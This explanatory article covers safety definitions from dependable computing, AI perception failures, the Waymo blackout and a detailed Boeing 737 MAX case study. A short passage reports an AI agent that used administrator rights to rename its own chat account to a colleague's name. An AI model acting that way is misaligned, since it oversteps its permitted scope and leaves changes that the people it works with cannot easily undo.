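# Safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences in AI-driven systems

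## What "absence of catastrophic consequences" means

In dependable computing, safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for a system's users and its environment. Dependable computing is the branch of computer engineering concerned with systems people have to rely on, such as flight controls, radiation therapy machines and ATMs. Engineers in this field use "safety" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to refer to the worst outcomes, and use other terms for ordinary malfunctions. The definition predates current AI, but researchers now apply it to driverless cars and to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software.

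The wording came from a long effort to settle the field's vocabulary. A joint committee of two professional bodies began the work in 1980, and a synthesis followed in 1985 and a book in 1992. Later authors usually cite the 2004 version by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. It divides dependability into five attributes, which the table applies to a robotaxi, or self-driving taxi.

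| Attribute | Definition | What its loss could look like in a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The car accepts no rides |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The car breaks off a trip halfway |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and environment | The car kills a pedestrian |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | A corrupted update overwrites the car's maps |
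| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modifications and repairs | Engineers cannot correct a known defect |

Avizienis and colleagues say that systems generally need availability, integrity and maintainability, but that the need for reliability or safety depends on the application.

### The system and its environment

In this vocabulary, a system is anything that interacts with other things. Those other things are its environment, and the boundary is where the system and its environment meet. A user is a part of the environment that receives service from the system. A user doesn't have to be a person. For example, a brake controller is a user of the route-planning software that sends it commands.

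Avizienis and colleagues include hardware, software and humans in a system's environment, along with the physical world. A database that an AI agent can edit is therefore part of the agent's environment, and so are the people whose records it holds. The environment of a program that trades shares is a market, which includes the exchange's computers, other traders' programs and the savers whose pensions depend on the prices. An erased database or a collapse in prices can be a catastrophic consequence even if nobody is physically injured.

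*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a harmless case with the same structure. An agent in a simulated software company had to find out from a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. It used its administrator rights in the company chat to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would have left the renamed account in place.

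The system's boundary is partly a matter of choice. When the remote staff who assist a robotaxi service's cars are slow to answer, the delay is a fault inside the system if the boundary includes the staff, and a disturbance from the environment if it doesn't. The boundary should include more than the AI model. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, treats safety as a property of whole systems because a model's output hurts nobody until a machine or a person acts on it.

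### From fault to failure

A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong part of the system's internal state, and a failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Suppose a robotaxi uses a neural network to list the people and objects ahead from camera images, and the network was trained on too few images of people in yellow clothing, an example from Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. The gap leaves a fault in the network, which may lie dormant for months if nobody in yellow crosses the car's path. When a construction worker in a yellow jacket steps into the lane, the image activates the fault, and the network produces a list with no person on it. This incorrect list is an error inside the car. The error propagates when the planning software uses the list to compute a path through the spot where the worker stands.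 The failure occurs when the error reaches the car's outward behaviour and the car does not brake.

The error can be stopped before it gets that far. A radar echo from the same spot could contradict the list, or a plausibility check could reject it because an object has vanished between two frames. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapted the 2004 chain to learned perception and grouped such measures under post-processing. On this account, a safety-related failure occurs only when post-processing does not compensate enough for the model's wrong output, so that an unsafe action can follow. Burton calls the worker in yellow a triggering condition, an input that exposes a weakness already in the model.

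The chain repeats from one level to the next. The network is a component of the car, so its failure to list the worker is a fault in the car. The car's failure to brake is an external fault for the traffic around it.

In AI agents, most of a run can pass between a fault and the visible failure. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The median fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A language model did the annotation, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. There is some outside support for the early origin of faults. In 37 of 88 runs with human labels, the fault came before the step that annotators had marked as decisive. The two steps need not coincide, because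 the decisive step is the one whose correction would have saved the run.

Fields define "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international standard in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the resulting defect in the software, so the error comes first. This section uses the 2004 paper's order, from fault to error.

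Even a failure does not always cause harm. If the car does not brake but the worker jumps clear, nobody gets hurt. Safety engineers therefore work with hazards, which are system states that lead to harm when conditions are bad enough. The textbook chapter gives the example of a delivery robot that goes too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot may spend hours in that state on an empty pavement without hurting anyone. Designers cannot control who walks there, but they can keep the robot out of that state, so a safety analysis usually starts from a list of hazards.

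### Minor and catastrophic failures

Engineers sort failures into severity levels by their consequences and usually set a maximum acceptable probability for each level. The criterion for severity may be the length of an outage when they assess availability, and the possible danger to human lives when they assess safety. The number of levels and the permitted probabilities differ between industries. Civil aviation uses numerical targets, which matter in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX.

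Avizienis and colleagues define minor and catastrophic failures, the two ends of their severity scale, by comparing the harm with the benefit of correct service. A failure is minor if the harm is about as large as that benefit, and catastrophic if the harm is "orders of magnitude, or even incommensurably, higher." Suppose a robotaxi brakes for a shadow. The passenger loses a few seconds of a ride worth perhaps twenty dollars, so the failure is minor. If the car kills a worker, the failure is catastrophic. Some people would try to calculate how much greater that loss is than the value of the ride, and others would refuse to, but the word "incommensurably" means the definition covers both views.

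Under this definition, a single death can count as a catastrophe. In public debate, a catastrophe is an event with many victims, and a law may set its own threshold, as California's SB 53 does for the most advanced AI models. The 2004 test is instead based on the ratio of harm to benefit, so the same serious side effect may be tolerable in a device that keeps its user alive but catastrophic in one that plays music.

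However, the comparison does not specify whose benefit counts. The passenger benefits from the ride, but the worker in the road bears the danger and gains nothing from it. An operator who adds up the benefits to all customers could make almost any single injury look small. The definition works best when the same person receives both the benefit and the harm, as with a medical device, and less well for a vehicle on a street.

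Avizienis and colleagues use the same distinction to define a fail-safe system, one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. They distinguish this from a fail-halt system, whose failures consist only in stopping, though people often treat the two as the same. For many machines they do coincide, because a printer or a lathe that stops does no damage, but a flight-control computer that stops in mid-air is fail-halt without being fail-safe. A fail-safe design needs a safe state, a condition that the system can enter after a failure without causing serious harm. A train can usually reach one by stopping on the track, but an airliner at cruising height has no safe state within reach, so its designers have to keep essential functions running through a failure.

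### Why "absence" is a matter of probability

No real system would be safe if we took "absence" literally. Avizienis and colleagues say one should understand all the attributes in a relative and probabilistic sense, since faults are unavoidable and no system is ever totally safe. For the same reason, they give a second definition of dependability, which helps decide when a system that sometimes fails deserves trust. Under this definition, a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable.

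Protection reduces danger but does not eliminate it. Suppose a dangerous error arises in a car once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and a check catches 99 per cent of such errors. One error then gets through every 100,000 hours. A second check of the same quality reduces this to one in 10 million hours, but only if the two checks fail independently. If low sun blinds the cameras both checks rely on, the second adds little. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several protections fail for one shared reason, and it is a frequent reason why impressive safety estimates turn out to be wrong.

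In practice, the aim is to limit how often a harm can occur or how severe it can become. A lower error rate limits frequency, while a speed limiter limits severity by capping the energy of a collision, whatever its cause. Some designs enforce such limits with a guard, a separate and usually simpler component that checks an AI component's outputs and blocks or replaces dangerous ones, as in research on aircraft collision avoidance.

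Lawyers and the public often hold the stricter reading. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, compared European rules on automated driving and distinguished absolute notions of safety, which tolerate no risk, from relative ones, which tolerate a sufficiently low risk. They argue that a rule written with the absolute notion in mind leaves developers unsure what the law requires and could keep the technology off the road. A car that took no risk would hardly move, so it would not provide the mobility people buy cars for.

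Their argument supports the relative reading, but the probabilities that reading depends on can be hard to estimate. Random hardware faults have measurable rates because parts wear out in regular ways, but design faults do not. Khlaaf stresses that software fails systematically, meaning that the same defect produces the same failure under the same conditions until someone changes the design. The probability of such a failure is the probability that the triggering conditions arise, which may be unknown. Avizienis and colleagues conceded in 2004 that many experts thought it unfeasible to evaluate safety against accidental design faults, or considered the results meaningless, because the necessary probability theory was missing or not widely accepted. Safety can therefore be relative and probabilistic even if nobody can reliably quantify it.

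### Safety, reliability and availability

A system can be reliable and still be dangerous. The textbook chapter *Safety* uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a pressure tank for flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls and a valve that releases gas above a set pressure is safer, because the valve limits the pressure behind any accident. An engineer who counts only failures per year will see the benefit of thicker walls but miss the benefit of the valve.

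Khlaaf argues that a software system can cause harm even when nothing breaks and it meets its specification. For example, an automated car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A car that always does so by cutting in front of other traffic is perfectly reliable by that standard. Safety needs an additional requirement, and Khlaaf gives one: the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The 2004 taxonomy can classify this case as a specification fault because it judges correct service by the intended function, not just the written specification. The taxonomy acknowledges that people often recognise such faults only from their consequences.

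Some researchers measure the safety of AI systems separately from other aspects of performance. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (2019) sorts outcomes into success, task failure and harmful failure, and counts any run in which the network caused harm as a harmful failure, even if it completed the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its average reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

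The opposite combination, a safe system that keeps stopping, occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of the city and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and left cars waiting. The outage had slowed the same fallback for many cars at once. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

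Stopping kept the cars from running anyone over but sharply reduced their availability, and Avizienis and colleagues had named safety and availability as attributes that can conflict. But stopped cars can also cause harm by delaying emergency vehicles. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is hard to reconcile with the fleet of about 1,000 that Axios reported unless SFCTA counted stoppages rather than cars. San Francisco acknowledged in a filing to the state regulator that its records could not give a full picture of the effect on emergency response. The reported delays still show that whether a stop is safe depends on the surroundings. A car that could stop safely at the kerb on a quiet evening can block a fire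 engine if it stops in a junction during a blackout.

### Freedom from unacceptable risk

Many safety standards are based on risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, adapts this approach and defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli traces the idea to William Lowrance's 1976 work on acceptable risk. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses the similar phrase "absence of unreasonable risk".

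Habli's definition differs from the 2004 one first in its use of the word "harm", which has no minimum size. Safety engineers traditionally meant physical injury by it, then damage to property, and more recently damage to mental health and the natural environment. Some writers on AI add discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and damage to democratic institutions. Habli wants engineers to consider all of these systematically and include them in safety work where they are causally relevant, but does not insist that they all count as safety issues. A video feed that makes millions of people lose a little sleep can be unsafe under Habli's definition, whereas the failure looks minor under the 2004 contrast because each loss is about as small as the pleasure the feed provides.

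The other difference lies in the word "unacceptable". Avizienis and colleagues also refer to acceptable frequencies and severities, but they treat these as part of a specification that the parties agree on. Habli treats acceptability as a social question that depends on who is asked to accept the risk and what they get in return. In Habli's view, the people a system affects, or representatives they trust, should take part in the decision and know how risks and benefits fall on different groups. This addresses the gap illustrated by the construction worker. Koopman and Widen give the example of a hypothetical technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Pedestrians would have a strong objection even though total harm falls. Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low overall risk is only one.

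*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, notes that safety has no single concise definition. Participants suggested both "avoiding harm" and "avoiding catastrophic failures".

The best argument for the older definition is that it prevents developers from offsetting a rare but lethal defect by removing a thousand small annoyances, as they could if safety were measured by total harm. It also keeps the task finite, because a team can work through a few dozen ways a machine might kill someone but could never list everything that might upset someone. Reliability, availability and integrity cover lesser failures, but they cover social harms less well, since a feed that keeps people awake may be reliable, available and intact.

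In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for counting all harms. They oppose the view that AI safety research is mainly about catastrophes from future systems. That view is narrower than the 2004 definition, but much of their reasoning applies to both. Small and large harms often share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of what is in its training data. Researchers who study only the bomb instructions may miss a remedy already found for hate speech. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that companies could profess concern about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of present products.

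They anticipate the worry that catastrophic risks would then lose priority. They reply that these risks would lose only their automatic priority, and would still come first wherever work on them prevents more harm than the alternatives. This reply is sound if people can compare the merits fairly. Rare disasters make this hard because they leave little data until they happen, whereas common harms can be counted every week. A comparison based on measured merit is therefore likely to favour the common harms. A reasonable compromise is to let everyone affected help decide which harms matter, as Habli proposes, and to treat catastrophic harms separately, so that reductions in other harms cannot offset them.

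### What learned components change

Both definitions assume that someone can say what the system should do. Engineers can test a conventional program against its specification, but a learned component has examples instead. Burton points out that a specification for "detect a pedestrian in the road" would have to state which features make something a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much cover the network must find one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Habli calls the gap between what people want from an AI system and what they manage to write down "under-specificity". This gap is widest in general-purpose language models, whose developers often avoid naming any particular purpose.

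Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract. Let A(i) mean that an input i satisfies the assumptions about operating conditions, and let G(i, M(i)) mean that the system's output M(i) for that input satisfies the safety guarantee. The ideal is then:

For every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Nobody can prove this for all possible street scenes, so Burton instead uses a measured failure rate, λ, which is the number of tested inputs that satisfy A but violate G, divided by the number that satisfy A. The system passes if 1 − λ exceeds an agreed threshold. With 20 violations among a million valid test images, λ is 0.00002. The formula weights every tested image equally, but some scenes are far more common in traffic than others. If the 20 violations all involve low winter sun and the test set contains few such images, the failure rate on a December afternoon will be much higher than λ. Burton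 accepts that any such figure only approximates the failure rate in use.

An engineer could narrow the uncertainty about ordinary software by reading the code. Large neural networks are much harder to interpret, and Habli counts this opacity as a second obstacle. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the cause may be a piece of drug marketing in its training data, which is difficult to trace. In the 2004 terminology, people can observe the failure and sometimes the error, but they cannot observe the fault, and it is hard to show that a repair has removed it.

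Conditions also change after testing ends. Engineers limit this problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. A human driver notices when a sudden downpour makes the road unsuitable, but a driverless car has to detect for itself that it has left its domain. Koopman and Widen consider this harder than making the stop that follows, because the unfamiliar feature may be missing from the training data. They also expect a long tail of hazards, each very rare but together numerous enough to matter, some of which will appear only after the cars are in service. Khlaaf proposes operational design domains for AI in general, arguing that nobody can assess the risks of a model that may serve any purpose.

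Since proof is impossible and test figures are uncertain, developers in several industries present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim that a robotaxi will not run people over might rest on three narrower claims: that the detector finds pedestrians in the stated conditions, that the brakes respond in time, and that the car stops somewhere harmless when fog sets in. Each needs its own evidence, and critics can challenge each one separately. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, developers also have latitude to define what "safe" means for their product. An outside reader should therefore check that definition before the evidence, because even a flawless argument can rest on a definition of "safe" that is too weak to protect anyone.

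## Boeing's 737 MAX: how a deadly hazard was rated too low

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down in response to a false sensor reading. MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning, but it is relevant to AI because it shows how hazard identification works and how it can fail. Boeing applied civil aviation's mature procedure for identifying hazards to MCAS almost six years before the first crash, and its engineers identified the right hazard but rated it too low.

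### How aviation grades hazards

The procedure is a functional hazard assessment, which engineers begin before they settle on a design. They list the functions of the aircraft and then of each system, and consider what would happen if each function stopped or acted when it should not. They grade the consequences for the aircraft and the people in it, and the grade sets a limit on how probable the failure may be.

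One such function is trim. An airliner's tail carries a horizontal stabiliser, a small wing whose angle a motor can change. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting this angle until they no longer have to push or pull steadily on the control column. If the motor stops, they can turn a wheel by hand, which is tiring but manageable, but if it runs by itself, the nose may drop further than they can correct. Engineers therefore grade loss of trim separately from unwanted trim.

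The classes below come from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the first crash.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Looser than for major failures |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
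| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; the crew may not perform tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion |

The 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had only three classes, and KNKT's background chapter pairs "major" with one in ten million under that scheme. Boeing used four classes, and KNKT's analysis of MCAS uses the figures in the table.

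The one-in-a-billion limit comes from rough arithmetic. The usual derivation starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. It then assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gives each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, which is too long to test directly, so engineers have to use analysis to argue for such a figure. The limits of testing also matter for Waymo's robotaxis.

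Many other industries use IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows a rate of dangerous failures between one per 100,000 hours and one per million hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between one per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is at the strict end of SIL 4.

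An aviation class describes how bad a failure would be, whereas a SIL describes how dependable a protective function must be, given the risk it must remove. A chemical plant with a relief valve and few workers nearby may need only a SIL 1 shut-off system, even though an explosion could kill someone. Software fails systematically, as Khlaaf stresses, so neither scheme requires engineers to measure its failure rate. Instead, the grade determines how rigorously they must develop and check it.

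### What MCAS did, and how it grew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the new engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training, according to KNKT, Indonesia's transportation safety agency.

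MCAS addressed both concerns by trimming the nose down. It acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

In late 2012 Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. At that time MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated the failure "major" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in routine flying, and "hazardous" only in the wider operational envelope.

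In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could use up its whole range. Boeing reviewed the hazard and kept the grade because it considered high-speed flight the more severe case, and the limit there had barely changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tested the larger movement in the simulator. It reproduces a Boeing note that pilots tried it there and rated it minor, but KNKT writes in its analysis that no simulator test reached 2.5 degrees. Boeing also left the new limit out of the stabiliser's safety assessment, so KNKT thinks the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it.

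The grade also affected how closely Boeing had to examine the failure. For hazardous and catastrophic failures, engineers must carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, which works out what happens when each part fails, and a fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes. Neither was required for a major failure, so Boeing did not have to do the analyses most likely to show that the grade was too low.

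The rating also allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers that alternate between flights. MCAS ran on the active computer and used only that computer's sensor. KNKT notes that Boeing could have considered a design with two inputs but was not required to for a hazard rated "major".

KNKT roughly estimated how often such a sensor fails. About 250 MAX aircraft had flown some 2,000 hours each with two sensors, giving one failure in a million sensor-hours. An estimate from one event is very uncertain, and Boeing's longer record suggests a lower rate of about one in ten million hours, based on 25 false stall warnings around take-off, mostly from these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. The choice of grade mattered much more than the choice of estimate, because both rates are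 well within the limit for a major failure but far above the limit for a catastrophic one. KNKT's rate is 1,000 times that limit and Boeing's is about 100 times.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's hazard rating depended on pilots correcting the failure quickly. The NTSB lists four assumptions, all consistent with FAA guidance: pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the normal controls, need no exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. KNKT adds that Boeing expected pilots to respond within three seconds.

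Boeing tested these assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose dropping. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. A false high reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit. The problem was therefore much clearer in the simulator than it would be to a crew in flight. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts.

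Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would restore the trim each time. In March 2016, the month it raised the limit, Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews should not expect to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any malfunction.

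KNKT points out that the probability analysis leaves out human error, even though designers often rely on the crew to contain a failure. In effect, the analysis assumes that pilots always respond correctly. If one crew in 100 responded wrongly, KNKT's sensor estimate of one failure in a million hours would give a combined rate of one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

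### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, fitted a replacement left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. It read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes 40 seconds before the crew used two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. They flew on, trimming by hand, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. In the maintenance report, the captain mentioned the disagreeing instruments but not the stick shaker or the runaway trim, and mechanics returned the aircraft to service.

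The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, within Boeing's assumed reaction time, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had run for ten seconds. MCAS activated more than 20 further times over about six minutes. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too small. The force on the column reached 103 pounds (47 kg), above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

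After this crash, an FAA emergency directive told pilots to use the cutout switches if MCAS malfunctioned. On 10 March 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, its left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right. According to the NTSB, citing the preliminary investigation, the crew used the cutout switches but had not yet trimmed the aircraft back to level, so they still had to pull hard on the column. The flight recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS activated five seconds later and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

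Investigators disagreed about the second crash. According to the flight-tracking company Flightradar24, Ethiopia's final report gave the activation of MCAS as the only probable cause. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports the NTSB's reply that the crew could have recovered if they had followed the procedures available at the time. The NTSB may be right that this crew could have recovered, but Boeing's hazard rating was justified only if ordinary crews would recover almost every time. Two of the three crews that met the failure on these flights lost the aircraft.

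Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. In a summary of its review, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues first: MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of trim it could apply. Boeing also had to supply fault trees for MCAS, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022). The original hazard rating had not required that analysis.

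### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson, who devised the pressure-tank example, argues that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The MAX fits this only partly, since each crash began with a false sensor reading. But MCAS responded to that reading as specified, by moving the stabiliser, and a more reliable trim motor would only have made it more likely that this dangerous command was carried out.

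Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which people, software and organisations have to keep the whole system within safe limits. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on this work to set out what any controller needs, whether pilot or program. It needs a goal that includes the safety limits, ways to observe and act on the process it controls, and a model of how that process behaves. Many accidents happen because the model does not match reality. The pilots' model of the MAX, for instance, did not include MCAS.

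Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. An analysis of MCAS could run as follows.

The losses to prevent are deaths and the destruction of the aircraft. One hazard is a stabiliser so far out of trim that pilots can't hold the aircraft level with the column. Another is an approach to a stall, which MCAS was meant to help prevent. The first hazard gives a design constraint that automatic trim must never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column alone.

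The analyst then maps the control structure, meaning who controls what and what feedback they receive. The pilots and MCAS both move the stabiliser. The pilots get feedback from the trim wheel, the force on the column and the alerts, while MCAS gets one angle from one sensor. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted electric nose-down trim, but Boeing designed the MAX so that this did not work while MCAS was operating. At a higher level, Boeing controls what pilots know through manuals and training, and the FAA oversees Boeing, partly through Boeing employees who do certification work on its behalf. The outdated safety assessment was a gap in the feedback from Boeing to the FAA.

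**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could create a hazard.

| Type of error | MCAS trims the nose down | Pilots trim the nose up |
|---|---|---|
| Missing command | No trim as the aircraft nears a stall | No trim after a false activation |
| Unsafe command | Trim while the true angle of attack is normal | Trim as the aircraft nears a stall |
| Wrong timing | Another activation before the pilots have restored balance | Trim only once the column is very heavy |
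| Wrong duration | Movement beyond what the column can counter | Trim that ends before the aircraft is in balance |

Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of each unsafe action. A checklist that the US road safety regulator NHTSA published for automated lane centring includes flawed control algorithms, corrupted inputs and faulty sensor calibration. Applying the last of these to MCAS leads directly to the miscalibrated Lion Air sensor. Pilots might stop trimming too soon, probably because nobody had told them MCAS would start again five seconds later.

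This analysis has the benefit of hindsight. Boeing's team had already thought of repeated activations, and an analyst who shared its confidence in pilots might have dismissed the same entry in the table. But STPA would have made that harder, because it has no severity grade that lets a team skip the search for causes. It also includes the pilots in the system under analysis, so the team would have had to explain their likely mistakes too.

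### Can probabilities and benchmarks show that a system is safe?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of multiplying the probabilities of individual component failures, obtaining a tiny number and then ignoring the danger. Those probabilities often come from the components' manufacturers and assume proper maintenance, and multiplying them can leave out interactions between parts.

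Boeing's analysis of the MAX's air data system considered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by a false reading from the other, and treated these as independent events. If each had a probability of one in ten million, the probability of both would be one in 100 trillion. Boeing judged the combination to be less likely than even the limit for catastrophic failures required. This offered little assurance about MCAS, because one false reading was enough to activate it. The assumption about maintenance also failed, since the repair company had no written instructions for the device it used to test the Lion Air sensor.

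Kroll and colleagues also blame business pressure. They report that Boeing told regulators the system had been used successfully in a military tanker, the KC-46, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

They see a similar mistake in AI when developers treat a benchmark score as evidence of safety. The "AUC" in their title, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model distinguishes between two categories. It measures how a component performs in tests, but harm depends on how people use the component. One of their examples is a model that selected patients in the United States for extra medical care, using the cost of their past care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had received less care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs and could have sent help to the wrong people even if it had predicted costs perfectly.

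However, regulators need numbers to decide whether to approve an aircraft. They cannot tell from a list of unsafe control actions how much risk remains or whether another year of work would be worthwhile. Without a threshold, a company under commercial pressure can argue about each item separately. Leveson replies that the probabilities are unknowable, which is often close to true for software and human behaviour.

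Numbers are still useful, though more for rejecting a design than for proving one safe. A high failure rate in one essential part is enough to reject a system, but a low total failure rate means little if the list of failures is incomplete or one of them has the wrong grade. If Boeing had graded the hazard as catastrophic, either estimate of the sensor's failure rate would have ruled out a single-sensor design. Kroll and colleagues describe a comparable use of numbers at large internet companies, where managers agree in advance on how much service failure they will tolerate and delay new features once a product exceeds that limit. The limit gives engineers grounds to refuse new features, provided that managers honour it.

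### Systems analysis of AI

Researchers have used Leveson's approach to develop plausible explanations of accidents involving automation and AI. Dobbe discusses a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance feature, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla stressed that drivers had to stay attentive, but the NTSB found that the design let them rely too much on the automation and disengage for long periods. Like Boeing with MCAS, Tesla was counting on a person to catch the failure. Dobbe suggests constraints under which the car must either detect crossing lorries or operate only where missing one cannot create a hazard.

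Dobbe also applies the framework to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system. The system used illegitimate inputs, its operators had not worked out what a false accusation would do to a family, and no safeguard stopped the process. Many families fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Testing the scoring model's accuracy would not have revealed most of these problems.

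There is less evidence that STPA prevents harm from AI. Kroll and colleagues review several studies that apply it or related methods to AI and see substantial progress in making systems fit for high-stakes uses. One, by Jatho and colleagues (2023), found that a sociologist was particularly valuable as a critic during the analysis. But Rismani and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners struggled to connect controls on individual components with hazards in the whole system. Kroll and colleagues still consider it an open question whether the method is as useful for AI, and they call for research on how such methods perform in practice. They also warn that people may mistake a completed analysis for a safe system, especially if the analysis is very detailed.

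The specification gap that Burton describes makes hazard analysis difficult for learned components. An analyst could state in one sentence when MCAS would move the stabiliser. For a pedestrian detector, the analyst can name the unsafe action, such as failing to brake, but not the images that will trigger it. For a general-purpose language model, even the list of unsafe actions is hard to complete, which complicates the hazard analysis of frontier models under laws such as California's SB 53.

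## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance: proofs and guards

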